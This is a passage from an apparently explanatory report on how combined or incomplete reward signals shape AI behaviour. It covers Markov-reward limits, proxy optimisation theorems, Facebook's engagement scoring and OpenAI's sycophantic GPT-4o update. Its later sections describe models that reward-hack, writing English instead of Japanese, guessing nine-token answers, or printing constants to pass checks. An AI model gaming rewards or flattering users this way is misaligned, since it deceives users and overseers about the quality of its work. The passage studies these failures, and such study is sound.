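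However, the reward for a step can depend on everything that came before it. Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the present situation and action, and guaranteeing one requires the fifth condition. Suppose an assistant can end a conversation by leaving the decision to the would-be founder or by urging them to wait. Leaving the decision to them is better if the assistant has already explained the flaw, and urging them to wait is better if it has not. The earlier message reverses which ending is better, but multiplying by a factor γ between 0 and 1 can only shrink the gap between them. A Markov reward based on one message at a time therefore can't express this preference, though a grader who reads the whole conversation can.

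Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had already proved, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent might take. For each definition, they find an environment and a task that no Markov reward can express there. One example is to always walk in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is.

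Another of their examples requires an agent to act differently in two situations. Suppose a user wants exactly one reminder a day to take a break, in the morning or the evening. Let a be the reward for a morning reminder and b the reward for an evening one, with no reward for staying silent. One reminder must earn more than none, so a and b must both be positive. But then two reminders earn a + b, more than either alone. If the assistant could remember whether it had already given a reminder, the developer could solve this by rewarding only the first one.

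Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues studied very small environments, most with four states and three actions, and sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies at each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable Markov reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also provide a reasonably fast algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. However, the algorithm requires a known environment, and a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A reward that suits an assistant's work with students may therefore not suit its work with patients or lonely people.

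### When several objectives fit into one reward

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask which goals with several objectives a single Markov reward can express. It can express all of them if it only has to make one chosen fixed policy the best. But training seldom finds the best policy, so they require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the mediocre ones that training may produce. They prove that a single Markov reward can meet this standard for a rule that combines average scores only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum.

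This excludes four rules that might appeal to a developer, apart from trivial cases:

- Judge a policy by its lowest average score.
- Give one value strict priority over the others.
- Count how many values reach a set level.
- Maximise one value once another has reached a minimum.

Skalse and Abate compare their result to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi showed that if the preferences of a group and of each of its members satisfy the rules for gambles, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

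The result can sound like a proof that one reward cannot protect a person from a lopsided outcome. But every rule on the list applies to a policy's average scores, so the result doesn't cover rules that apply to each person's outcome. A developer who trains a model on single replies can take the lowest of a reply's four scores and use that as the reward. It is one number, it isn't a weighted sum, and it favours the balanced reply to the founder. (The section on floors, minimums and curved scores covers how well such rewards work in practice.)

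Risk aversion is harder to express when rewards build up over many steps. Skalse and Abate show that, with the usual discounting, no Markov reward can represent a nonlinear function of another reward's total. Risk aversion requires such a function. For example, someone might prefer a certain $900,000 to an even chance of $2,000,000 because, to them, $2,000,000 is less than twice as good as $900,000. Silver and colleagues' claim that a single reward can represent risk aversion is therefore true of rewards that can depend on the whole history, but generally false of Markov rewards.

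Skalse and Abate mention an exception for environments in which only one path leads to each state. They give it little weight because building the reward would normally require detailed knowledge of the environment. A conversation with a language model has this structure, because the model's state is all the text so far and can be reached in only one way. A grader can therefore wait until the conversation ends and apply any curve to the result. The exception doesn't help when one person has many separate conversations, unless both the model and the grader have a record of the earlier ones.

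### Goals beyond any single reward

A goal that breaks one of the first four conditions cannot be expressed as a single reward, even with more memory. Completeness fails if two good lives are incommensurable, and continuity fails if one value has strict priority over another. Abel and Ho list strict priorities, constraints and "good enough" standards among the kinds of goal that can express more than a Markov reward can.

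In the 1950s the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that without continuity, gambles still have numerical utilities, but each utility is a list of numbers in order of priority, and a later number matters only if the earlier ones tie. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extend this result to agents that act step by step, and find that two numbers are necessary under a simple condition they call "safety first". The condition holds if some outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. The agent then first compares gambles by their probability of staying safe, and uses ordinary reward only to break ties.

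A large weight also fails to imitate strict priority when outcomes are uncertain. With rounded scores, giving honesty 31 times the weight of each other value works when outcomes are certain. But suppose a reply has a 3% chance of scoring 0.1 lower on honesty and is certain to score 0.1 higher on attention. The expected loss is 0.03 × 31 × 0.1, or 0.093, which is less than the gain of 0.1, so the reward favors the reply despite the risk to honesty. A larger weight only lowers the probability at which this happens.

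Flourishing probably doesn't need such a strict rule. If misleading a user counted as the unsafe outcome, an assistant would have to prefer a useless reply to a very helpful one with a one-in-a-billion chance of misleading someone. Putting a very large weight on avoiding that outcome, while still sometimes allowing tiny risks, is arguably closer to what people want.

Freedom is harder to set aside because it depends on what people could do as well as on what they do. Skalse and Abate call tasks with this kind of dependence "modal". Their example is an instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting point, even if it never does. In a single known environment, an ordinary reward can express this instruction, because a developer can list the places from which the agent can return. But no ordinary reward can express a modal task in every environment, unless the task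 doesn't really depend on what is possible.

Sen's capabilities have the same structure. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving both go without food, but only the first could choose to eat. Similarly, two people might follow an assistant's advice every day, though one could easily manage without it and the other has lost touch with everyone else they used to ask. If their conversations were identical, a reward computed from the text would give both the same score for autonomy. To tell them apart, the grader would need to know what else each person could do.

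## What happens to the values a score leaves out?

If a reward can't measure what else a person could do, it gives that part of their freedom a weight of zero. The same is true of any value that a developer forgets, can't measure or finds too expensive to grade. The omission does little harm if improving the scored values also improves the missing one. It does more harm when the values compete for something limited, such as space in a reply, and when training optimizes the score heavily. Economists encountered the same problem in studying pay.

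### Paying for the part of a job that can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication to drill the basic skills that tests cover. The opponents thought a fixed salary would be better.

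In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer sees only noisy measurements of the results. Pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus rate for each measurement. The worker chooses the efforts that maximise:

expected pay − cost of effort − cost of risk

The last term is there because noisy measurements make pay unpredictable, which workers dislike. In the main version of the model, how hard a worker finds the work depends only on total effort across all tasks, so an hour of test practice is as hard for a teacher as an hour of discussion. If only test practice earns a bonus, even a small bonus gives the teacher a reason to spend every hour on test practice. A teacher on a fixed salary who would do a fair day's work without a bonus has no reason to neglect discussion.

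The opponents can therefore be right even when test scores are accurate and teachers respond strongly to bonuses. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for the tasks that compete with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this helps explain why so many employers pay fixed wages. They also suggest grouping tasks by how easy they are to measure, so that one worker has strong incentives for the easily measured tasks and another has weak incentives for the rest.

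The advice about incentives also applies to language models, even though they earn no wage and aren't averse to risk. A developer could train a model heavily on mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and lightly on personal advice, where graders miss much of what matters.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI directly. They assume that a task has more dimensions of quality than the evaluators score, and that the model has limited resources to spread across them. The model then behaves as if each dimension had this weight:

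scored: λ × weight in the reward + (1 − λ) × true weight

unscored: (1 − λ) × true weight

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation drives the model's behaviour, as opposed to developer goals the model has already absorbed. Whenever λ is above zero, the model puts less effort into unscored dimensions than it should. The reward can also weight scored dimensions wrongly. If raters struggle to tell a pleasing wrong answer from an uncomfortable right one, the reward gives satisfaction too much weight relative to accuracy, and the model becomes sycophantic.

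Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". Their proof supports a weaker claim. It compares the trained model with the best possible use of its resources, not with the model before training, so a model that falls short of the best possible may still have improved.

They also argue that the problem grows when models use tools, because any two tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair matters, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions of quality and 20 tools create at least 210. With one check per tool, coverage would fall from about 18% to under 10%. But coverage counts every dimension equally, and many of those interactions may hardly affect the user.

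### Four goods and a fixed budget

Suppose an assistant has four units of effort to divide among autonomy, attention, relationships and honesty. The true value of its reply is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts, so additional effort on any one of them adds less and less value. The best division is one unit each, which gives a true value of 4. The developer's score uses the same formula but leaves out honesty.

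| Effort on honesty | Effort on each other good | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 3.24 | 3.95 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 3.42 | 3.74 |
| 0 | 1.33 | 3.46 | 3.46 |

Optimisation raises the score from 3 to 3.46 but lowers the true value from 4 to 3.46. No positive weights for the other three goods would protect honesty, because moving effort from honesty to those goods always raises the score.

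Most of the loss in true value comes as honesty nears zero. Taking the first half-unit from honesty raises the score by 0.24 and lowers true value by only 0.05, while taking the last tenth of a unit raises the score by 0.04 and lowers true value by 0.27. Stopping early would therefore avoid most of the loss. If the model has absorbed some concern for honesty, that helps less than one might hope. When Wang and Huang's λ is 0.8, the model puts about 0.05 units into honesty and the true value is 3.67.

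The effect of leaving out a value also depends on where the model starts, and it does the most harm to a model that was already treating people well. An assistant that began by putting only half a unit into each good would have a true value of 2.83, and optimising the incomplete score would raise that to 3.46.

### The incomplete-proxy theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about a person who gives a robot an incomplete goal. They make four main assumptions:

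- The person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better.
- Every attribute uses up a limited resource.
- The robot's score covers only some of the attributes and rises with each of them.
- The robot keeps improving the score until it is as high as it can go.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the score omits ends up at its lowest possible level, because the robot could still convert any amount above that level into something the score includes.

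A second theorem shows that if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimisation will eventually reduce the person's overall value to any given level, however low, or below it. This holds for every incomplete score exactly when, for any level of value, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns help to satisfy this condition because each further unit of a scored attribute adds less value relative to the resources it uses.

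The loss in the square-root example stops at 3.46 because effort on honesty can't go below zero. The theorem's harsher conclusion applies only to goods that can get far worse, which may include a person's health or trust in others.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Overall value is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If the feed starts at 3 for each of the first two and 6.4 for each of the others, the total is 18.8. When the score covers only revenue and engagement quality and the two rise together, the total first climbs to 20, where all four attributes equal 5, so a company that checked overall value early on would see it improve. The total then falls to about 14.1 as diversity and well-being reach zero.

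One remedy is to stop the robot from changing any omitted attribute, so that every gain in the score is a real gain. This is hard because the robot must avoid changing things that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is to keep changing the score. The person scores whichever attributes currently add the most value for the resources they use, lets the robot make a small improvement, and then chooses again. This is guaranteed to work only if the robot moves slowly compared with these updates and doesn't destroy goods the score leaves out for no gain. If it might destroy them, the person's safest choice is to switch it off at once.

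Combining the two remedies can reach the best outcome. Suppose the assistant starts with 2.5 units on autonomy and 0.5 on each other good, for a true value of 3.70. In each round, the developer scores only a good that has too much effort and one that has too little, and freezes the other two:

1. Scoring autonomy and attention moves both to 1.5, and true value rises to 3.86.
2. Scoring autonomy and relationships moves both to 1, and true value rises to 3.93.
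3. Scoring attention and honesty moves both to 1, and true value reaches 4.

Every round used an incomplete score, so a score can leave things out and still be useful for a while. But the developer had to know which good was scarcest each time, so they had to measure honesty well enough to notice that it was low.

### How rarely a proxy is unhackable

Skalse and colleagues define a simplified score as safe under any amount of optimization only if it never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true goal. They illustrate how easily a score can fail this test with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to its owner.

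If the three rooms are equally valuable to clean, a score that counts only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the true order of two cleaning plans, although it sometimes calls a tie where one plan is better. A score that counts only the attic wrongly ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A score can safely ignore details only when they matter little enough. For example, a score that treats all three rooms alike is safe if their true values are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen. If the kitchen is worth 3, that score wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

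Even the safe scores fail if the robot can act at random. Under the score that ignores the kitchen, a robot that cleans the attic one time in ten and does nothing else earns 0.1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen earns 0, even though the owner would much prefer it.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Across all policies, including those that act partly at random, a score is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true goal does or gives every policy the same value. The result still holds when considering only policies that score nearly as high as possible, or only those that are almost free of randomness. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a flourishing score that omits something people care about will nearly always be hackable in this sense.

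A useful unhackable score that is not equivalent to the true goal is possible in more cases when the list of possible policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues stated that such a score always exists if the list includes at least two different behaviours. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the behaviours must not all lie along one line. Two policies always lie along one line, and if the true goal ranks one higher, any score that distinguishes them must either agree completely with that order or reverse it.

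Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is very strict. One misranked pair of policies makes a score hackable, even if training would never find either one. For example, a score that rewards a robot for washing dishes wrongly ranks that above solving climate change, but the error poses no practical danger. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that holds for any amount of optimisation. It doesn't predict how often training will go wrong, which depends on where a model starts and how far it moves.

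### Proxies that work until someone optimises them

*Correlated Proxies* treats a score as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true goal across the situations and actions that arise under a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. In one of its examples, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic on a simulated road. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times, because the two go together in ordinary human driving. When training maximised average speed, the correlation broke down and journeys took longer than under the base policy. The same pattern appeared in simulations of pandemic control and blood-glucose regulation, and in training a language model on human preferences.

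Something similar could happen with advice. When a model is fairly candid, the replies users like best may also be the most helpful, because clear writing improves both ratings and helpfulness. But we can learn little about flattery from that correlation if the model hardly ever flatters. Once training makes flattery common, users can give high ratings to replies that don't serve their interests.

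*Correlated Proxies* proposes subtracting a penalty from the score when a policy moves away from the base policy. If the penalty is large enough, any increase in the penalised score guarantees an improvement in the true goal. The penalty can be smaller when the score and the true goal are more strongly correlated. Developers already use a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. *Correlated Proxies* recommends a chi-squared penalty instead, applied to the situations a policy reaches as well as to its actions.

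The two penalties differ most for rare behaviour. Suppose training raises the share of flattering replies to 50%. If they made up 1% of replies at the start instead of 10%, the KL penalty is about 3 times as large, and the chi-squared penalty is nearly 14 times as large. The chi-squared penalty therefore discourages behaviour that was too rare to affect the correlation much. Penalising changes in the situations a policy reaches gave better true results in all of the paper's test environments. But any penalty of this kind also makes it harder for a model to lose the faults it started with.

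Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had already measured this breakdown in 2023, using a large reward model in place of human judgement and training smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised a language model against a small reward model, its score from the large one rose at first, then levelled off and fell. The early rise was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the language model had moved from its original version. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines when developers train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and when they pick the highest-scoring of many replies.

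That work left open how much preference data is needed to support a given amount of optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the KL divergence a developer allows. A small K wastes data, while a K much larger than log M risks over-optimisation. The researchers tested how the best gain depends on M by training reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, then using each one to choose among up to 8,192 replies per prompt. For the smallest reward models, growth in proportion to the square root of log M explained 99% of the variation in the best gain, compared with 57% for growth in proportion to M. Growth in proportion to log M fitted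 almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

Under the formula, the ceiling on gains rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. A developer with 300,000 comparisons would need to square that number, to 90 billion, to raise the ceiling by about 40%.

Collecting more comparisons also can't add a value if the people or models doing the comparing leave it out. In the experiment, the 70-billion-parameter model both labelled the data and judged the results, so the test couldn't detect anything missing from that model's judgement. Aouad and colleagues did not test with human preferences or train the language model, and they leave both to future work.

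### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts in its News Feed. Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the company would give priority to posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people". Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the aim was to improve users' well-being. According to internal documents, the company also made the change because people had been commenting and sharing less.

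The company needed a number for "meaningful". According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, an internal note set these weights for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. It counted a comment as "significant" if it had at least five different words or similar units of text. One such comment was worth as many points as 30 likes, regardless of whether it offered condolences or an insult.

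Facebook staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and used experiments to predict how many more posts people would write if they received extra likes or comments. The experiments measured what keeps people posting, which is not the same as what is good for them. Many survey respondents cared little about having their posts reshared, yet a reshare counted at least five times as much as a like. Reactions counted for five points because Facebook took them as a sign of a stronger emotional effect (Nieman Lab, 2021).

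The change had some of the intended benefits. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports, based on internal memos, that the change slowed the fall in comments and that people found posts from close connections more meaningful. But the points did not depend on whether a post was true or a comment was kind, and publishers and political parties, like the teachers in the multitask model, shifted their effort to what earned points. One party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

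Facebook changed the formula several times. In spring 2020, it stopped boosting civic and health posts for being likely to draw comments or reshares from people further down a chain of reshares. Early tests had shown that this reduced false content. Staff also proposed doing the same for all posts in countries at high risk of violence, partly because the software that identified civic posts missed many of them there. The company cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points and then planned to cut it to zero from October 2020. Memos that Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* describe plans to stop counting bullying and posts that beg for engagement.

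Zuckerberg resisted extending the spring 2020 change more widely. The employee who presented the proposal wrote afterwards, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI (meaningful social interactions) was the score being corrected, so a correction could go ahead only if it didn't lower that score much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy, updating the score, cannot work under that rule, because an update is meant to give up some of what the score measures for something it has missed.

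The case is good evidence that an incomplete score can change what people produce. It is weaker evidence against adding scores together, because the main problem was what each score measured. Giving comments fewer points would have reduced the reward for both insults and condolences, and no set of weights could separate the two without some measure of tone. Much of the evidence about publishers and political parties is also self-reported. BuzzFeed, for example, complained that divisive posts did best, but it depended on Facebook for traffic.

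The case also doesn't show that the formula made the public more divided. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) describes experiments around the 2020 US election in which people saw less content from like-minded sources. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. But this is the company's own summary, and the experiments changed the sources people saw, not the points the formula gave to comments, so they don't rule out that the formula had an effect.

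Facebook still combines many predictions to rank posts. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes several machine-learning models that work together and change often.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had added users' ratings of the model's replies to the reward. OpenAI believes the update weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

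Adding a signal can do this without anyone touching the old one. Suppose the main signal gives the would-be founder's balanced reply 0.6 and the reassuring reply 0.4, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. With the main signal alone, the balanced reply leads by 0.2. If ratings make up a share f of the reward, its lead is:

0.2 × (1 − f) − 0.4 × f = 0.2 − 0.6f

The reassuring reply scores higher once ratings make up more than a third of the reward, even when the main signal still has the larger share. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its reward weights.

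OpenAI says its automated evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model, which it later called "the wrong call".

The user trial was a poor check because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that OpenAI had added to the reward. A model trained to earn approval would be expected to do well in such a trial. The expert testers were useful because they judged something that both the reward and the trial left out.

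OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. It changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day. It then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to treat behavioural problems such as deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good.

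This case bears more directly on combined scores than Facebook's does, because the balance between signals seems to have mattered. But it does not isolate that cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's account includes no comparison of models trained with and without the new signal. The ratings themselves may also have been at fault. (The next section covers experiments in which every channel is valid.)

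OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, says the update focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Measuring satisfaction later should catch some of what an instant rating misses, because a founder whose business fails within a year may think less of the reply that encouraged it. But the founder may instead blame bad luck and stay satisfied with the reply, never learning that the plan had a flaw the assistant could have pointed out.

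## Can adding up valid rewards cause reward hacking?

OpenAI's account of its sycophantic update doesn't settle whether combining signals was enough to cause the problem, because users' ratings may have been a poor measure to begin with. Experiments on smaller models can separate the two causes. Researchers train a model on the sum of rewards that a program can check exactly, such as whether an answer is right and whether it is short. They track the model's performance on the main task as well as its total reward. In several of these experiments, the total rose while the model got much worse at the main task.

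### What gets lost in the total

Very different answers can have the same total reward, and dividing by the group's standard deviation also hides how far apart the totals are. *GDPO* (2026) gives an example with two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards. The first answer fails both. If the second passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, and if it passes both, they are 0 and 2. GRPO computes the same advantages in both cases, so it reinforces an answer that passes both no more strongly than one that passes only one.

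Rewards with equal weights can also have very unequal influence. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, calculated how closely the advantage follows each reward when groups are large. If the rewards are uncorrelated:

correlation with the advantage = standard deviation of the reward ÷ standard deviation of the total

If two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 are added with equal weight, their correlations with the total are about 0.20 and 0.98. Training then optimizes almost entirely for the second reward. A developer can't tell this from the weights alone, because each reward's influence also depends on how much its score varies among the model's answers. If a grader gives nearly every reply 0.8 for autonomy, autonomy will hardly affect training.

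*GDPO* and *MO-GRPO* propose normalising each reward separately within the group before adding them. Two uncorrelated rewards then each have a correlation of about 0.71 with the advantage, whatever their original spread.

### A translator that stopped translating

Ichihara and colleagues tested their method, MO-GRPO, on translation from English into Japanese. One reward measured accuracy and the other how easy the Japanese was to read. When a Llama model with three billion parameters was trained on the sum of the two rewards with GRPO, its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, but its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by writing in English. A separate judge model preferred its output to the untrained model's in only 35.6% of comparisons, compared with 68.8% for the same model trained with MO-GRPO.

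The same thing happened with translation into Chinese. The untrained model answered in a language other than Chinese 14.7% of the time. Training with GRPO raised this rate to 68.7%, while training with MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%.

These rewards were not really valid, though, because the readability score rated English as easy Japanese or Chinese. Correcting for this flaw helped nearly as much as changing how the rewards were combined. When the researchers added a large penalty for replies that weren't in Chinese, such replies dropped to 1.2% of GRPO's output, and the judge preferred GRPO's translations to the untrained model's 71.5% of the time, compared with 74.0% for MO-GRPO.

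Giving every value equal influence can also be wrong. In the business plan example, the two replies differ by 0.5 on honesty and by 0.3 on each other value, so a plain sum gives honesty more influence than any other single value. Normalising each value separately removes that extra influence. The reassuring reply then leads on three values and the balanced reply leads on honesty, all by the same margin. The balanced reply therefore wins only if honesty has more than 3 times the weight of each other value, up from 1.8 times without normalisation. Ichihara and colleagues themselves warn that equal treatment can be a mistake when priorities differ, as they do between safety and style.

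### Total reward up, accuracy down

In a cleaner test, Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on maths problems with equally weighted rewards for a correct answer, the required format, and a reasonable length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model was increasingly writing short, correctly formatted answers that were wrong, and the gain of about 0.70 from format and length together outweighed the 0.17 lost on accuracy.

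Nearly any answer can satisfy the format and length rewards, so a model learns them first. Its progress on accuracy, which is harder, can then stall, because GRPO can reinforce accuracy only when a group contains both right and wrong answers. If all problems were equally hard, a model that was right 25.8% of the time would produce at least one right answer in 91% of groups of eight. A model that was right 9.0% of the time would do so in only 53% of groups. In the rest, every answer would be wrong, and the advantages would depend only on format and length.

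Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), keeps changing the weights during training. It sets each reward's weight by multiplying three factors. The first grows when the reward's average lags behind the others, the second when its scores vary a lot relative to that average, and the third when the reward has stopped improving. The results below are averages over three sets of maths problems, on a scale from 0 to 100.

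| Model | Accuracy | Format | Length | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

Training with fixed weights made the model worse at maths than it was before, yet that model has the best overall score. The overall score is the plain average of the same three qualities the model was trained on, so it can't be used to detect a fault in that average. A developer who evaluates a model with the same combined score used to train it will therefore conclude that the training succeeded.

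Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what someone wants from the model. AMRP's model is 23.19 points ahead on accuracy but 49.01 points behind on format and length combined, so it is better only for someone who values accuracy more than about 2.1 times as much as each of the others. Most people who want a maths problem solved probably value it that much, but someone who valued all three equally would have no reason to object to the fixed weights.

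A test on answering questions with citations avoids this dependence. On a set of open-ended questions, training a Llama model with fixed reward weights raised its citation score from 38.87 to 71.71 but lowered its correctness from 21.67 to 14.83. AMRP scored higher on both, with 76.98 on citations and 65.33 on correctness. The fixed weights therefore did worse however the two scores are weighted, including by the sum they were meant to maximise.

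Adaptive weights suit values that can rise together, but they would help the would-be founder less. Suppose every prompt were like the founder's and the model wrote only the two replies in the example. Under AMRP's default settings, honesty gets more than 1.8 times the weight of each other value only while more than about 16% of replies are reassuring. Above that share, training favours the balanced reply. Below it, honesty no longer lags enough to get the extra weight, so training favours the reassuring reply again. The model would therefore settle at hiding the flaw in about one reply in six.

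### Why the easier reward wins

Li and colleagues asked when this kind of failure is bound to happen. Their model has a primary reward that is hard to earn, such as a correct answer, and an auxiliary reward that is easy to earn, such as a short one. Each is either 0 or 1, and a policy chooses among three actions:

| Action | Chance of primary reward | Chance of auxiliary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
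| Shortcut | η | 1 |
| Real attempt | η + (1 − η)ρ | η |

Here η is the chance that a single answer earns both rewards, and ρ is the chance that a real attempt earns the primary reward when it doesn't earn both.

The theorem covers any symmetric rule for combining the rewards, meaning that swapping the two scores doesn't change the result. One success must also score higher than none, and two successes at least as high as one. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO drives the policy towards always taking the shortcut, even if the policy mostly made real attempts at first.

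The proof rests on a simple comparison. Both actions are equally likely to earn both rewards. The rest of the time, the shortcut earns one reward for certain and the attempt earns one only with probability ρ. If the rule is a plain sum, the shortcut's expected lead is:

(1 − η) × (1 − ρ)

With η at 0.1 and ρ at 0.9, the lead is only 0.09. Li and colleagues calculate that a policy starting with 45% real attempts and 5% shortcuts first makes more real attempts, because they earn far more reward than doing neither, and then switches to shortcuts. If the true weights are 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, the policy ends with a true value of 0.19, when it could have reached 0.83.

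The theorem assumes a single prompt, average updates without sampling noise, and unlimited training. From some starting points, the shortcut needs about a million updates to take over, far more than any real run uses. The theorem doesn't cover unequal weights or MO-GRPO, which sometimes preserves real attempts in the same model. The shortcut also isn't always the worse result. If the primary reward truly matters w times as much as the auxiliary one, the shortcut is worse only when ρ × w is more than 1. When ρ is 0.3, for example, correctness has to matter more than 3.3 times as much as brevity for the shortcut to be worse.

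### Nine-token answers

Li and colleagues then trained real models. In the main brevity experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B on hard maths problems for 500 steps. The model could earn one reward for a correct final answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and both correctness and length were measured exactly.

| Training reward | Problems solved within four tries | Average length (tokens) | Answers both correct and short |
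|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 brevity | 0.213 | 9 | 0.200 |
| Lower of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 |
| Li and colleagues' gate | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 |

The model trained on the sum stopped working through problems and just put a guessed number in an answer template. Short correct solutions were possible, since the model trained with the gate produced more of them. This is the best evidence that adding up valid rewards can cause reward hacking, although that judgment again depends on how much correctness matters relative to brevity. With one attempt per problem, the sum-trained model's answers were always short and 20.7% were correct, while 70.5% of the gated model's answers were short and 43.8% were correct. The gated model is better if correctness matters more than about 1.3 times as much as brevity.

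Similar failures appeared in programming. When Qwen3-4B was trained with one reward for passing all tests and another for running in under 60 milliseconds, it solved 35.0% of problems within four tries, compared with 45.9% for the untrained model. Training on correctness alone raised the share to 59.3%. One program written by a smaller model printed a constant without reading its input. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the same pattern in a search agent trained on a weighted sum of correctness and four measures of good behaviour. Around step 1302, the behaviour scores were still climbing, but accuracy had begun to fall.

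The sum doesn't always fail this badly. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the sum kept reasoning within a 128-token limit. Its problems were easier, and it could already solve about 55% of them. It reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 76.6% when trained on correctness alone. This fits the theory, in which the shortcut has a smaller advantage on easier tasks.

The problem was harder to detect early in a larger model. Li and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on correctness plus a deliberately faulty reward for negative final answers. The model kept pace with correctness-only training for most of the run, so a check halfway through would have found nothing wrong, but its accuracy then collapsed to 0.044.

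### Smaller weights, the minimum and the gate

The rules in the brevity experiment differ in what they pay for each kind of answer:

| Answer | Equal sum | 0.9 and 0.1 | Lower of the two | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right and long | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Right and short | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

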